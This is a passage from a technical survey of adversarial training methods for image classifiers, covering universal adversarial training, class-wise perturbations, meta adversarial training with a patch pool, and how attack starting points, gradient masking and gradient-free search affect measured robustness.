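Larger steps do not remove this weakness. When Metzen and colleagues adapted SAT to patches, they used one patch for all 128 images in a batch and a step size of 0.2, so five steps could take a pixel from 0 to 1. Each pixel could reach any colour, but the attack still had only five gradients to find a pattern that worked on 128 images. They write that SAT's effectiveness depends on whether a few gradient steps can come near the worst case. SAT also restarts from random noise for every batch, even though the weights have barely changed and the previous batch's perturbation would probably still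 work.

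## How does universal adversarial training carry one perturbation through training?

Universal adversarial training (UAT), proposed by Shafahi and colleagues, keeps one perturbation throughout training and updates it with a single attack step per batch. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that an effective universal perturbation often takes many steps to converge. UAT spreads those steps over all of training.

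Call the stored perturbation δ. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Add δ to every image and update the weights once to lower the average loss.
2. Run the same images, still with δ added, through the updated network and compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign, then clip it to ±ε.
4. Keep δ for the next batch.

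Universal adversarial training has no inner loop and never resets δ. Shafahi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 80,000 batches of 128 images with ε = 8, so δ received 80,000 updates, compared with four for each perturbation in SAT.

Because the weight update comes first, the images in each batch carry a δ computed from earlier batches. AT and SAT instead fit each perturbation to the very images on which the network then trains. In UAT, δ raises the loss only if it works on images other than those it has just been fitted to, which is also what a universal attacker needs. (After the first pass through the data, δ has taken a step on every training image before, but only one step among hundreds.)

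Because UAT chooses δ before the batch arrives, δ can raise the expected loss no more than the worst universal perturbation would. UAT's average training loss is therefore at or below the universal risk, leaving aside the reuse of training images. The losses that AT and SAT minimise on attacked images would instead be at or above that risk if their attacks were perfect. A low UAT loss may mean that the network resists universal perturbations, or only that δ is weak.

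### Steps as large as the budget

The update in step 3 is

δ ← Π[ δ + ε · sign(E[ ∇L(θ, x + δ, y) ]) ]

where E averages over the batch. The step size equals the whole budget. With ε = 8, one entry of δ might develop like this:

| Batch | Entry before | Sign of gradient | Entry after moving by 8 | Entry after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | + | +8 | +8 |
| 2 | +8 | + | +16 | +8 |
| 3 | +8 | − | 0 | 0 |
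| 4 | 0 | − | −8 | −8 |
| 5 | −8 | + | 0 | 0 |

An entry that starts at 0 can only be −8, 0 or +8. One batch that pushes the other way moves it from a limit back to 0, and a second moves it to the opposite limit.

δ therefore has a short memory, even though the algorithm never resets it. Two equal signs in a row always leave an entry at the corresponding limit, whatever happened earlier. If the signs were random, half of all batches would repeat the previous sign, and most entries would depend only on the last few batches. An entry stays at one limit for long only if the same change keeps raising the loss on batch after batch. Shafahi and colleagues themselves note that δ is, more accurately, "mini-batch universal".

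### Other update rules

Shafahi and colleagues also tried two update rules that do not take the gradient's sign. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reversed to increase the loss, adds a fixed multiple of the gradient to δ. ADAM divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, so its steps stay similar in length whether the gradients are large or small.

To compare the rules, they plotted the network's accuracy just before and just after each update of δ. A larger drop means a stronger attack. If the attacker did nothing, UAT would become ordinary training. The sign rule produced the largest drop. With SGD, the two curves had no visible gap, probably because the loss depends only slightly on any single pixel value, so steps proportional to the gradient barely change δ.

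Attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network showed a similar difference. A universal perturbation built with plain SGD left the network with 42.6% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for the sign rule and 13.3% for ADAM. When SGD used momentum, which accumulates gradients over several steps, accuracy fell to 13.1%.

Networks trained with the SGD rule remained relatively vulnerable to universal perturbations. The sign rule and ADAM gave almost equal protection, within 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and ADAM gave slightly higher clean accuracy (94.3% compared with 93.5%). The sign rule did much better against an image-specific attack with 20 steps of PGD, with 17.2% accuracy compared with 2.6% for ADAM. Single-step adversarial training with a separate FGSM attack for each image, which takes about as much computation as UAT, had 0.0% accuracy under the same PGD attack. The sign rule thus gives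 some protection against attacks that UAT never simulates, though far less than seven-step AT, which had 45.8% accuracy.

### Getting both gradients from one backward pass

The alternating algorithm sends each batch through the network twice, once to update the weights and once to update δ, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Seven-step AT needs eight forward and backward passes per batch, four times as many as UAT.

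Shafahi and colleagues also offer a "low-cost" version that computes both gradients in the same backward pass and then updates the weights and δ together. Ordinary training already carries gradients back to the first layer, and extending them to the image adds little work, so training takes almost no longer than usual. They argue that the order of the two updates should hardly matter, because a universal perturbation does not depend on particular images.

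Their results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the low-cost and alternating versions both had 93.5% accuracy on clean images, but under universal attack the low-cost version had 86.1% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the alternating version. Shafahi and colleagues call this a slight decrease. On ImageNet at ε = 10, with the older network AlexNet, the decrease under attack was larger, from 42.0% to 28.3%.

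In the published algorithms, the two versions differ only in whether they compute the gradient for δ with the weights from before the update (the low-cost version) or after it (the alternating version). The update makes the network less sensitive to δ on this batch, so a gradient from before it may point towards a weakness that the update has already partly fixed. Some of the gap could also be chance, since neither comparison includes the spread over repeated runs.

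The low-compute version of UAT led to "free" adversarial training. Carrying perturbations from batch to batch has no clear benefit for image-specific attacks, but it makes more sense in UAT, where one δ has to work on every image.

### Can one perturbation keep up?

UAT assumes that one weight update changes the network only a little. Metzen and colleagues, who rely on the same assumption in MAT, argue that the problems of finding the worst perturbation before and after the update are closely related, so the old solution is a good place to start. The assumption becomes safer as training goes on because the learning rate, which scales each weight update, falls. In the CIFAR-10 runs, Shafahi and colleagues cut it from 0.1 to 0.01 halfway through and to 0.001 for the last quarter.

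Metzen and colleagues object that a single, slowly changing perturbation is not strong or diverse enough to make a network robust against all universal perturbations, and that the network can easily overfit to that perturbation even while it changes.

The criticism that UAT is slow applies more to the critics' own version than to the original. They changed each pixel value by 0.01 per batch on a scale from 0 to 1, so a patch pixel needs 100 batches with the same gradient sign to cross its range. For perturbations with ε = 20, crossing from one limit to the other takes about 16 batches, compared with two under the original rule. Small steps have the advantage of letting δ combine evidence from many batches, which full-size steps largely discard. UAT's results may therefore depend considerably on the step size, and the two groups' figures come from slightly different methods.

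UAT keeps only its latest perturbation, so lack of diversity is a problem at any step size. Suppose a network is vulnerable to two unrelated patterns. δ reaches the first, the network learns to resist it, and the gradient then moves δ to the second. The training images then no longer contain the first pattern, and the network may become vulnerable to it again. Pérolat and colleagues guarded against this by keeping every perturbation they made.

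Metzen and colleagues found some evidence of such gaps on Tiny ImageNet. They attacked networks throughout training and reused the resulting perturbations as starting points for later attacks. These attacks did more damage to UAT networks than attacks that started from random noise or real images, though part of the difference may come from reused perturbations having already had extra attack steps. UAT networks resisted patch attacks that started from random noise fairly well but failed against stronger ones.

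### One perturbation for each class

The best-tested extension of UAT replaces δ with one perturbation per class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, started by observing that a universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. When they attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". They had expected some imbalance, because universal perturbations tend to contain strong features of one class. When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in all ten.

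During training, each image carries the perturbation for its true class. The algorithm updates the weights and all the perturbations from one backward pass, as in low-cost UAT. Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of UAT for comparison. Both methods trained at ε = 8, and the test attack was a single universal perturbation:

| Data and network | UAT, clean | UAT, attacked | Class-wise, clean | Class-wise, attacked |
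|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 76.0% | 71.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 80.2% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, Wide ResNet | 89.0% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy under attack rose in every case, usually with no loss of clean accuracy. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In a batch of 128 images, each CIFAR-10 perturbation would get its gradient from about 13 images, but each CIFAR-100 perturbation from only one or two, and often from none. Benz and colleagues tested only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the method might need much larger batches to handle all of them.

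The class-wise method addresses the lack of diversity by using a different perturbation for each class, which can make its training attack stronger than any universal one. However, it risks label leaking, because a network could learn to recognise the class from the perturbation. The high clean accuracies suggest that the networks did not depend on this clue.

Class-wise perturbations can be a practical attack when the attacker knows the class in advance. An attacker who puts stickers on stop signs knows the class, and the camera stickers of Li and colleagues had to work on only one class of object. Benz and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody could use class-wise perturbations as an attack in practice because the attacker does not know the true class of a future image.

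The Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 lost 0.1 points under attack, which would make it nearly immune if the test attack was close to the worst case. But the attack that Benz and colleagues describe always starts from zero, so their figures don't show what a search from other starting points would find.

Xu and Singh measured how much of this robustness a solver could prove. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, provable robustness was 0.87% for UAT and 1.51% for the class-wise version, the figure they reported for earlier methods. Their own training method reached 39.88% in the same comparison (the paper's introduction gives 35.62%), but its clean accuracy was 63.12%, compared with over 94% for the other two.

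The low figures do not show that UAT's robustness is illusory, because the solver's test is much harder than a universal attack, and neither UAT nor the class-wise method trains the network for it. The solver considers five images at a time, so a perturbation counts against the network even if it works on only those five. The solver can also fail to prove robustness that exists.

### Generators in place of a stored perturbation

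UAT stores one perturbation, whereas a generator can supply many, as in Hayes and Danezis's defence. *The Power of Many* (2025) also takes this approach, using a network called a Universal Adversarial Augmenter that is trained in advance to turn any image into an attacked one. The network needs one forward pass per image and no attack steps.

"Universal" here means that the perturbations are intended to work against many different classifiers. The augmenter still produces a new perturbation for each image, so it is closer to a low-compute substitute for AT's inner loop than to UAT. The paper's main comparison, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, includes attacks such as FGSM and PGD as well as geometric distortions, but no universal perturbation.

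Other recent work on universal perturbations has moved away from UAT's design. Sun and colleagues cite UAT as an existing defence, but their adversarial training experiments use image-specific attacks and precomputed universal perturbations. They therefore provide no new measurements of a perturbation that is updated along with the model's weights.

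## What changes when training learns where its attacks should start?

Meta adversarial training (MAT) keeps a pool of patches throughout training and starts its attacks from them. Metzen and colleagues designed it to overcome both the weak random starts of AT and SAT and the lack of variety in UAT. Each image gets its own multi-step attack, as in AT, and part of the result goes back into the pool.

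### One batch of training

Each of the P stored patches has a fixed step size α and a target class, which is the class that the patch should make the model predict. For every batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each image, draw F stored patches at random, each with a random location. Paste them onto the image one at a time, compute the loss for the correct label, and keep the patch and location with the highest loss.
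2. Starting from that patch, take K sign steps towards its target class. The image and the location stay the same throughout.
3. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the finished patch.
4. Update the weights once to lower the loss on the images with the finished patches.

Because the attack has a target, each step lowers the loss for the target class t instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

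ξ ← Π[ ξ − α · sign(∇L(θ, x̃, t)) ]

Here x̃ is the image with the patch pasted onto it. Step 3 then changes the pool:

new start = (1 − σ) · old start + σ · result

(F is a number here, not the function from the first section that applies an attack. This σ is also unrelated to the weight that SAT gives to attacked images.)

Suppose a pixel in the stored patch has the value 0.40 and the step size is 0.04. If all five steps raise the value, it reaches 0.60, and the model trains on an image containing the patch with that new value. With σ = 0.25, the value stored in the pool becomes 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. If all five steps on the next image that uses this patch lower the value, it falls from 0.45 to 0.25, and the stored value returns to 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.40. The stored patch therefore moves only slightly when different images push a pixel in opposite directions, while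 changes that work on many images accumulate.

On Tiny ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues used P = 1,000, F = 5, K = 5 and σ = 0.25, with patches of 24 × 24 pixels that covered about 14% of each image. MAT chooses a patch separately for each of the 128 images in a batch, so each stored patch starts an attack about once every eight batches on average, and the weights change about eight times between uses. MAT therefore relies even more than UAT on the model changing slowly, although it can adapt the patch to the new weights over five steps instead of one.

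### The rule for updating the pool

Step 3 uses REPTILE, a rule from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018). Meta-learning uses training on many related tasks to make a new one quicker to learn. REPTILE draws a task, trains on it for k steps from the current starting point, moves the starting point part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with another task. Nichol and colleagues applied it to the weights of a neural network, whereas MAT applies it to the pixels of a patch, and each task is to fool the current model on one image.

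A good starting point need not be a good solution. In one example, each task is to recover a sine wave of unknown height and position from ten points. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on all the tasks together learns to output a flat line, and this training is useless as preparation for fitting any particular wave. A network trained with REPTILE also starts with a roughly flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on the ten points it closely reproduces the wave.

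The number of steps per task matters. With a single gradient step, REPTILE on average just follows the gradient of the mean loss over all tasks, which amounts to training on them together. Now suppose there are two steps, which use different mini-batches of data from the same task. Write ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ for the gradients of the two losses at the starting point. The first step has already moved the weights by −αḡ₁, so the gradient for the second step is approximately

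g₂ ≈ ḡ₂ − α · H₂ḡ₁

where the matrix H₂ describes how the second gradient changes as the weights change. On average over mini-batches, H₂ḡ₁ is half the gradient of the product ḡ₁ · ḡ₂, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The extra term therefore moves the starting point towards places where a step on one mini-batch also helps with the other. Its share of the update grows with the step size and with k − 1, so it disappears when k = 1.

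Metzen and colleagues use this analysis to argue that UAT, with its single step, may learn poor starting points. However, the analysis fits MAT only loosely. To reduce noise and computation, MAT uses the same image and location for all K steps, so the two gradients at the start are identical and their product is the squared length of one gradient. The extra term therefore favours patches from which the loss on that one image changes quickly, without accounting for other images. The formula also assumes ordinary gradient steps, whereas MAT uses only the signs of the gradients.

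This mismatch may not matter much in practice. When Nichol and colleagues let the mini-batches overlap, REPTILE performed as well as before. They also explain informally that REPTILE ends up close to the solutions of all the tasks, though they warn readers to take this explanation much less seriously than the formula. The informal explanation suits MAT better, since a patch close to the best patches for many images is at least a plausible universal patch.

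The finished patches are not universal, since each is optimized for five steps on a single image. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch overfits to its image, but expect the overfitting to be weak with ten steps or fewer.

Attackers can learn starting points too. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses REPTILE to learn an initial universal perturbation that adapts to a new target from a few images.

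### UAT as a special case

If the pool holds one patch, K = 1 and σ = 1, the update becomes

new start = 0 · old start + 1 · result = result

The attack updates the patch by one step, the model trains on it, and the next attack starts from the updated patch. UAT carries its perturbation forward in the same way. MAT and UAT match only in this rule, because UAT has no target class and averages the gradient over the whole batch, while MAT fits each patch to one image.

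Lowering σ does little by itself. With K = 1 and a step size of 0.04, the pixel in the earlier example moves from 0.40 to 0.44, and the pool receives 0.44 under σ = 1 or 0.41 under σ = 0.25, so a lower σ only makes the stored patch move more slowly. With K = 5 and a low σ, the model can train on an attack that has moved a long way while the stored patch changes gradually.

AT corresponds to σ = 0 with fresh random noise for each image, so nothing carries over. In the patch experiments of Metzen and colleagues, AT and MAT used the same number of steps and the same range of step sizes, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Five steps of 0.003 move a pixel value by only 0.015, and AT then discards the patch. MAT keeps a quarter of that movement, 0.00375, each time it uses the patch. If the direction stays the same, about 270 uses take the pixel across its whole range, so small steps can build a strong pattern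 in MAT but not in AT.

### Keeping the patches different

A pool of patches is of little use if they all converge on the same pattern. A classifier with C classes probably has at least C different weaknesses, because for each class some patch is best at making the model predict that class. A gradient-based search that has converged on one of these patches cannot easily move to another.

Metzen and colleagues therefore assign the targets in rotation. With 1,000 patches and Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, each class is the target of five patches. They scaled the pool roughly with the number of classes, and used ten patches for a traffic-light detector with four classes.

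Each patch also keeps its own step size, which the algorithm draws on a logarithmic scale at the start of training. Large steps allow a broad search of possible patches, and small ones allow finer adjustments. In these experiments, UAT and SAT update only one patch per batch, so they cannot vary the step size from image to image.

The starting patches can be random noise or pieces of real images. To make a patch from an image, the algorithm picks a training image of the target class and crops or shrinks it to patch size. A patch with "orange" as its target might begin as a small photograph of an orange, which already has some of the features that the model associates with the class. In tests against universal patches, using targets and starting from images both improved robustness. For universal perturbations, where the pool holds perturbations instead of patches, the starts were random and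 the step sizes were at most 0.02.

Choosing the worst of five draws may work against this variety. Suppose half of the patches were weaker than the rest on every image and at every location. One of them would start an attack only if all five draws came from that half, which happens about 3% of the time. The model would then train almost entirely on the other 500 patches. This imbalance should partly correct itself, because the model learns to resist the patches it trains on most often, and others then cause higher losses. The rarely used patches stay in the pool almost unchanged. If the model becomes vulnerable to one of them again, MAT can still find it, whereas UAT would have to rediscover the pattern.

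Each draw includes a new location, so part of the benefit of F = 5 may also come from finding a more damaging place for the patch.

More recent work supports the emphasis on variety. *IPG* (2025) notes that a single patch depends on the images used to make it and tends to exploit particular weaknesses of the model. The method generates many patches from different subsets of the data, with 200 epochs of optimisation per batch. Each patch takes far more computation than MAT's five steps, but the patches should be closer to those a real attacker would compute.

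### Learned starts in single-step training

Several groups have used learned starting points to make fast adversarial training work against image-specific attacks. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), a generator network trained alongside the classifier uses each image and its gradient to produce a starting point. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reuses earlier attacks. The method closest to MAT is in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024), which starts from universal perturbations: one for all images, one for each class, or several chosen by the images' features.

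Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same networks and training schedule. The accuracies below are under AutoAttack, and the time and memory figures are for Tiny ImageNet:

| Start of the training attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, one step | 43.1% | 16.3% | 135 | 4.6 |
| Random noise from a wider range, one step | 47.8% | 18.8% | 136 | 4.6 |
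| Earlier attacks, one step | 49.9% | 19.6% | 187 | 18.6 |
| One universal perturbation, one step | 49.4% | 18.9% | 183 | 4.6 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 19.8% | 476 | 4.6 |

Learned starts beat ordinary random noise by more than six points on CIFAR-10. But the random-noise models varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and widening the noise closed most of the gap. On Tiny ImageNet, a universal start was no better than wider noise, given the spread between runs, and training took about a third longer.

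The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the starting point. For example, the method that reuses earlier attacks also adds a penalty to keep the new perturbation close to where it started.

These results provide little evidence about universal patches, because the tests used image-specific attacks. Learned starts may help more with universal patches, because the start seems to matter little for multi-step PGD on small perturbations but much more when an attack takes only a few small steps on a patch.

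The high memory use in the third row probably comes from storing a perturbation for every training image. MAT's pool is much smaller. A thousand colour patches of 24 × 24 pixels contain about 1.7 million numbers, or roughly 7 megabytes at four bytes each.

### What the learned starts cost

For each weight update, MAT needs K + 1 forward and backward passes, the same as AT with K steps. Choosing the worst of F patches adds F forward passes, unless F = 1, when the algorithm draws a patch without computing its loss. The REPTILE update is a weighted average of two patches, so it takes almost no time.

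Metzen and colleagues report that MAT takes about two days on Tiny ImageNet using one V100, a data-centre GPU, which is one hour longer than AT. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes MAT as needing minimal additional computation, but this is true only compared with AT. MAT takes more than four times as long as ordinary training, which takes 11 hours.

One extra hour in two days, an increase of about 2%, is surprisingly little for F = 5. AT with five steps makes six forward and six backward passes, and MAT adds five forward passes. Training would take about 42% longer if every pass took equally long, or 28% longer if a backward pass took twice as long as a forward pass. The timing may refer to F = 1, or other work, such as preparing the images, may have taken up much of the two days.

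### The four training loops side by side

The table's settings for AT come from Mądry and colleagues, those for SAT from Mummadi and colleagues, and those for UAT from Shafahi and colleagues, all for perturbations on CIFAR-10. The settings for MAT come from Metzen and colleagues and are for patches on Tiny ImageNet. One pass means a forward and a backward pass together.

| Method | Images sharing one attack | Where the attack starts | Steps per batch | Kept between batches | Passes per weight update |
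|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 1 | Random noise | 7 | Nothing | 8 |
| SAT | 64 | Random noise | 4 | Nothing | 5 |
| UAT | 128 (the whole batch) | The perturbation from the previous batch | 1 | One perturbation | 2, or 1 in the low-cost version |
| MAT | 1, from a start that many images use | The worst of five patches drawn from the pool | 5 | 1,000 patches with their targets and step sizes | 6, plus 5 forward passes |

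## Why does the starting point of an attack change the robustness that is measured?

To measure how well a trained model resists universal attacks, researchers usually run stochastic PGD (S-PGD), which searches for much longer than is practical during training. S-PGD climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one. A different starting point can lead to a higher peak, which lowers the robust accuracy measured for the same model.

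### S-PGD step by step

For a universal patch, Metzen and colleagues run S-PGD as follows:

1. Choose a starting patch ξ.
2. Draw N images and a random patch location for each.
3. Paste the patch onto all N images and average the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of this average for every pixel value in the patch, and move each value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Return any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit.
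6. Go back to step 2 with new images and locations.

One update is therefore

ξ ← Π[ ξ + α · sign(∇ (1/N) Σ L(θ, F(xᵢ, ξ, rᵢ), yᵢ)) ]

where F pastes the patch onto image xᵢ at location rᵢ. For a universal perturbation, only F and Π change.

New images at every step keep the patch from fitting a small fixed set, but they also make the gradient noisy. The attacker can reduce the noise with larger batches or average it out over more steps. Mummadi and colleagues did one on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10 when they tested perturbations, and Metzen and colleagues relied on many steps for patches:

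| Test | Images per step | Steps | Images drawn per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| Perturbations, part of ImageNet | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| Patches, Tiny ImageNet | 64 | 2,500 | 160,000 |
| Patches, traffic lights | 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Once no small change to the patch raises the average loss, S-PGD has reached a local maximum and further steps achieve little. The accuracy measured there is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a more damaging patch may exist elsewhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

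For image-specific perturbations, the starting point makes a modest difference. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a 100-step PGD attack without restarts lowered a hardened CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%, while the same attack with 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from only 1,000 test images, so chance could account for a point or two of the difference.

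Results from restarts are also combined differently for universal attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as misclassified if any image-specific attack succeeds on it. Doing the same with universal patches would exaggerate the attacker's power, as in the toy case from the first section, because a single patch has to work on all the images. Metzen and colleagues instead report the lowest accuracy from any single attack run.

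### Four attacks and a search grid

Their first attack starts from random noise, the usual default.

The second starts from a real image, cropped or shrunk like the image-based patches in MAT's pool. For a perturbation, Metzen and colleagues rescale the image's intensities to fit the budget. They cite a finding that patches of texture can fool a model without any optimisation, and add that the attack becomes stronger if the attacker tries many images and starts from the one that causes the highest loss.

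The third attack passes the patch through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, before pasting it onto the images. The filter converts the patch into a grid of spatial frequencies, sets those outside a circle to zero and converts the result back into an image. Filtering rules out some patches, so the best filtered patch can't be more damaging than the best unrestricted one. But S-PGD sometimes finds stronger patches with the filter, because the loss is easier to maximize. For the 24 × 24 patches on Tiny ImageNet, the circle had a radius of 12, which kept about 79% of the frequency grid and removed mainly fine checkerboard patterns.

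The fourth attack, called a transfer attack, runs after every pass through the training data. It starts from whichever earlier patch causes the highest loss on the current model. Every five passes, an additional attack starts from noise. The transfer attack is meant to catch patches that still work on the finished model but that S-PGD can no longer find when it starts from noise or an image.

For each of the first three kinds of attack on Tiny ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues tried seven step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1 and three momentum values (0, 0.9 and 0.99), running each of the 21 combinations for 2,500 steps. With momentum, each step follows a sum of past gradients in which older ones count less, instead of only the latest gradient. At 0.99, a gradient from 100 steps ago still has 37% of its original weight, which helps average out noise from small batches.

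The step size also shrinks to 1% of its initial value over the run. Without momentum, a run with an initial step size of 0.0001 can therefore change a pixel value by only about 0.05 in total, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it tests little more than its starting patch. With an initial step size of 0.001, the limit is about 0.54, which is still not enough to turn a black pixel white.

Testing with a single attack setting can make a weak model look robust. When Metzen and colleagues attacked AT and SAT models starting from noise, only a few combinations of step size and momentum produced damaging patches. They suspect that some earlier work overestimated robustness because it used random starts with one step size and one momentum value.

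The attacks on the traffic-light detector also varied in the loss they used. One option was the training loss, another left out the part that scores whether an object is present, and a third ignored false detections to focus the attack on hiding real traffic lights.

### How a model can fit the start

UAT models on Tiny ImageNet had 41% accuracy when S-PGD started from noise and 9% when it started from real images. The attacker could use any patch of the same size in both cases.

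A likely explanation is that UAT trains the model against a single patch, which starts as noise and changes gradually. The model learns to resist each new version, which lowers the loss along the path an attack follows when it starts from noise. The patch may never come close to resembling part of a real image, and then the model is not trained to resist patches that do.

Suppose the average loss of an untrained defence has two peaks, both at 5. S-PGD reaches one from noise and the other from a photograph of an orange. Training on patches that start from noise lowers the first peak to 1 and leaves the second at 5. A test from noise now finds a loss of 1, although the worst patch does as much damage as before. Training might also reduce the measured loss without lowering the first peak. If it creates a small hill between the noise and the peak, S-PGD can stop on the hill. The transfer attack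 is useful in this second case because a patch found before the hill appeared is already past it.

The best evidence for this explanation is a comparison within MAT. Metzen and colleagues trained two versions that differed only in whether the pool of patches began as images or as noise. The version whose pool began as noise was much more vulnerable to attacks that started from images than to attacks that started from noise. They describe this as the same kind of overfitting as in UAT, but less severe.

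This comparison also leaves open whether the full version of MAT is as robust as it appears, because its pool and the image-based test attack start from the same kind of patch. A model can fit attacks that start from images just as it can fit attacks that start from noise. The low-pass and transfer attacks partly guard against overestimating robustness in this way, but neither was designed to look for starting points that MAT's pool lacks.

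Metzen and colleagues avoided starting test attacks from the patches in MAT's own pool because they thought this might bias the evaluation. Those patches are probably poor starting points, since the model has trained on them. Still, an attacker who knows the method could train another MAT model and use its pool. Adding such an attack to the evaluation could lower the reported minimum but not raise it.

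### When the gradients themselves mislead

A model can also resist S-PGD because its gradients don't help the attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues distinguish several causes. The model may contain operations with no usable gradient, change its inputs at random, or perform so many computations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

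Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's developers built a special attack for these codes, trained a CIFAR-10 model against seven steps of it, and reported 80% accuracy under the same attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced its jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of an ordinary adversarially trained model. They attribute this to training against a comparatively weak attack, so the model had fitted its training attack in addition to having masked gradients.

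UAT's failure looks different from that of thermometer encoding. The gradients of a UAT model clearly contain useful information, because they lead S-PGD to highly damaging patches when it starts from images. The attacker therefore needs a better starting point, not the better gradients that were needed against thermometer encoding. Some definitions of masking would still include UAT's failure, because a hill that stops every search from noise also makes the gradients near the noise misleading.

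Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradients work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

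They warned that these signs may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to this practice, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. A model with none of the five signs may still have masked gradients.

### Searching without gradients

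The second sign suggests checking directly by attacking the model with a method that uses no gradients. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a method for patches, called Patch-RS, which needs only the model's score for each class. It repeatedly makes a random change to the patch, runs the model again, and keeps the change only if the attack's loss improves.

Patch-RS starts from randomly placed squares in which each colour channel is either 0 or 1, so only eight colours occur. It then changes squares of decreasing size within the patch and, towards the end, one colour channel of one pixel at a time. When it attacks a single image, it also tries new locations for the patch, within a neighbourhood that shrinks during the search. This corresponds to the decreasing step size in S-PGD.

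The universal version computes the loss on 30 training images, with a random patch location in each. To avoid overfitting to those images, it draws 30 new images after every 10,000 queries to the model, up to a total of 100,000 queries. On a normally trained ImageNet network, patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, produced the attacker's chosen class 70.8% of the time. Patches computed with gradients on a different network and then transferred to this one did so 3.3% of the time.

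With full access to an ordinary model, gradients remain the better tool. In a test with image-specific patches of 20 × 20 pixels, a gradient attack fooled one network on 98.3% of images and Patch-RS on 87.8%. If Patch-RS does better than a gradient attack on a hardened model, something has therefore gone wrong with the gradient attack. (This reasoning doesn't carry over to every attack. When the attacker may change only a few scattered pixels, random search beats gradients even on ordinary networks, because choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem.)

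But the reversal doesn't prove masking, since Patch-RS also has a different starting point. If Patch-RS did more damage to a model than S-PGD started from noise but less than S-PGD started from images, the starting point would be the likelier explanation, because the strongest of the three attacks used gradients.

Gradient-free attacks have exposed overestimates of robustness. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found that accuracy under their attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD. Random search was also effective against a handwritten-digit model whose gradients take too much computation to obtain, because it optimises its interpretation of each image over many steps. An earlier attack that changed 12 pixels caused an error rate of 31%, and the random search of Croce, Andriushchenko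 and colleagues caused 55%.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

Researchers design an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Standard adversarial training was among the nine, and its results held up.

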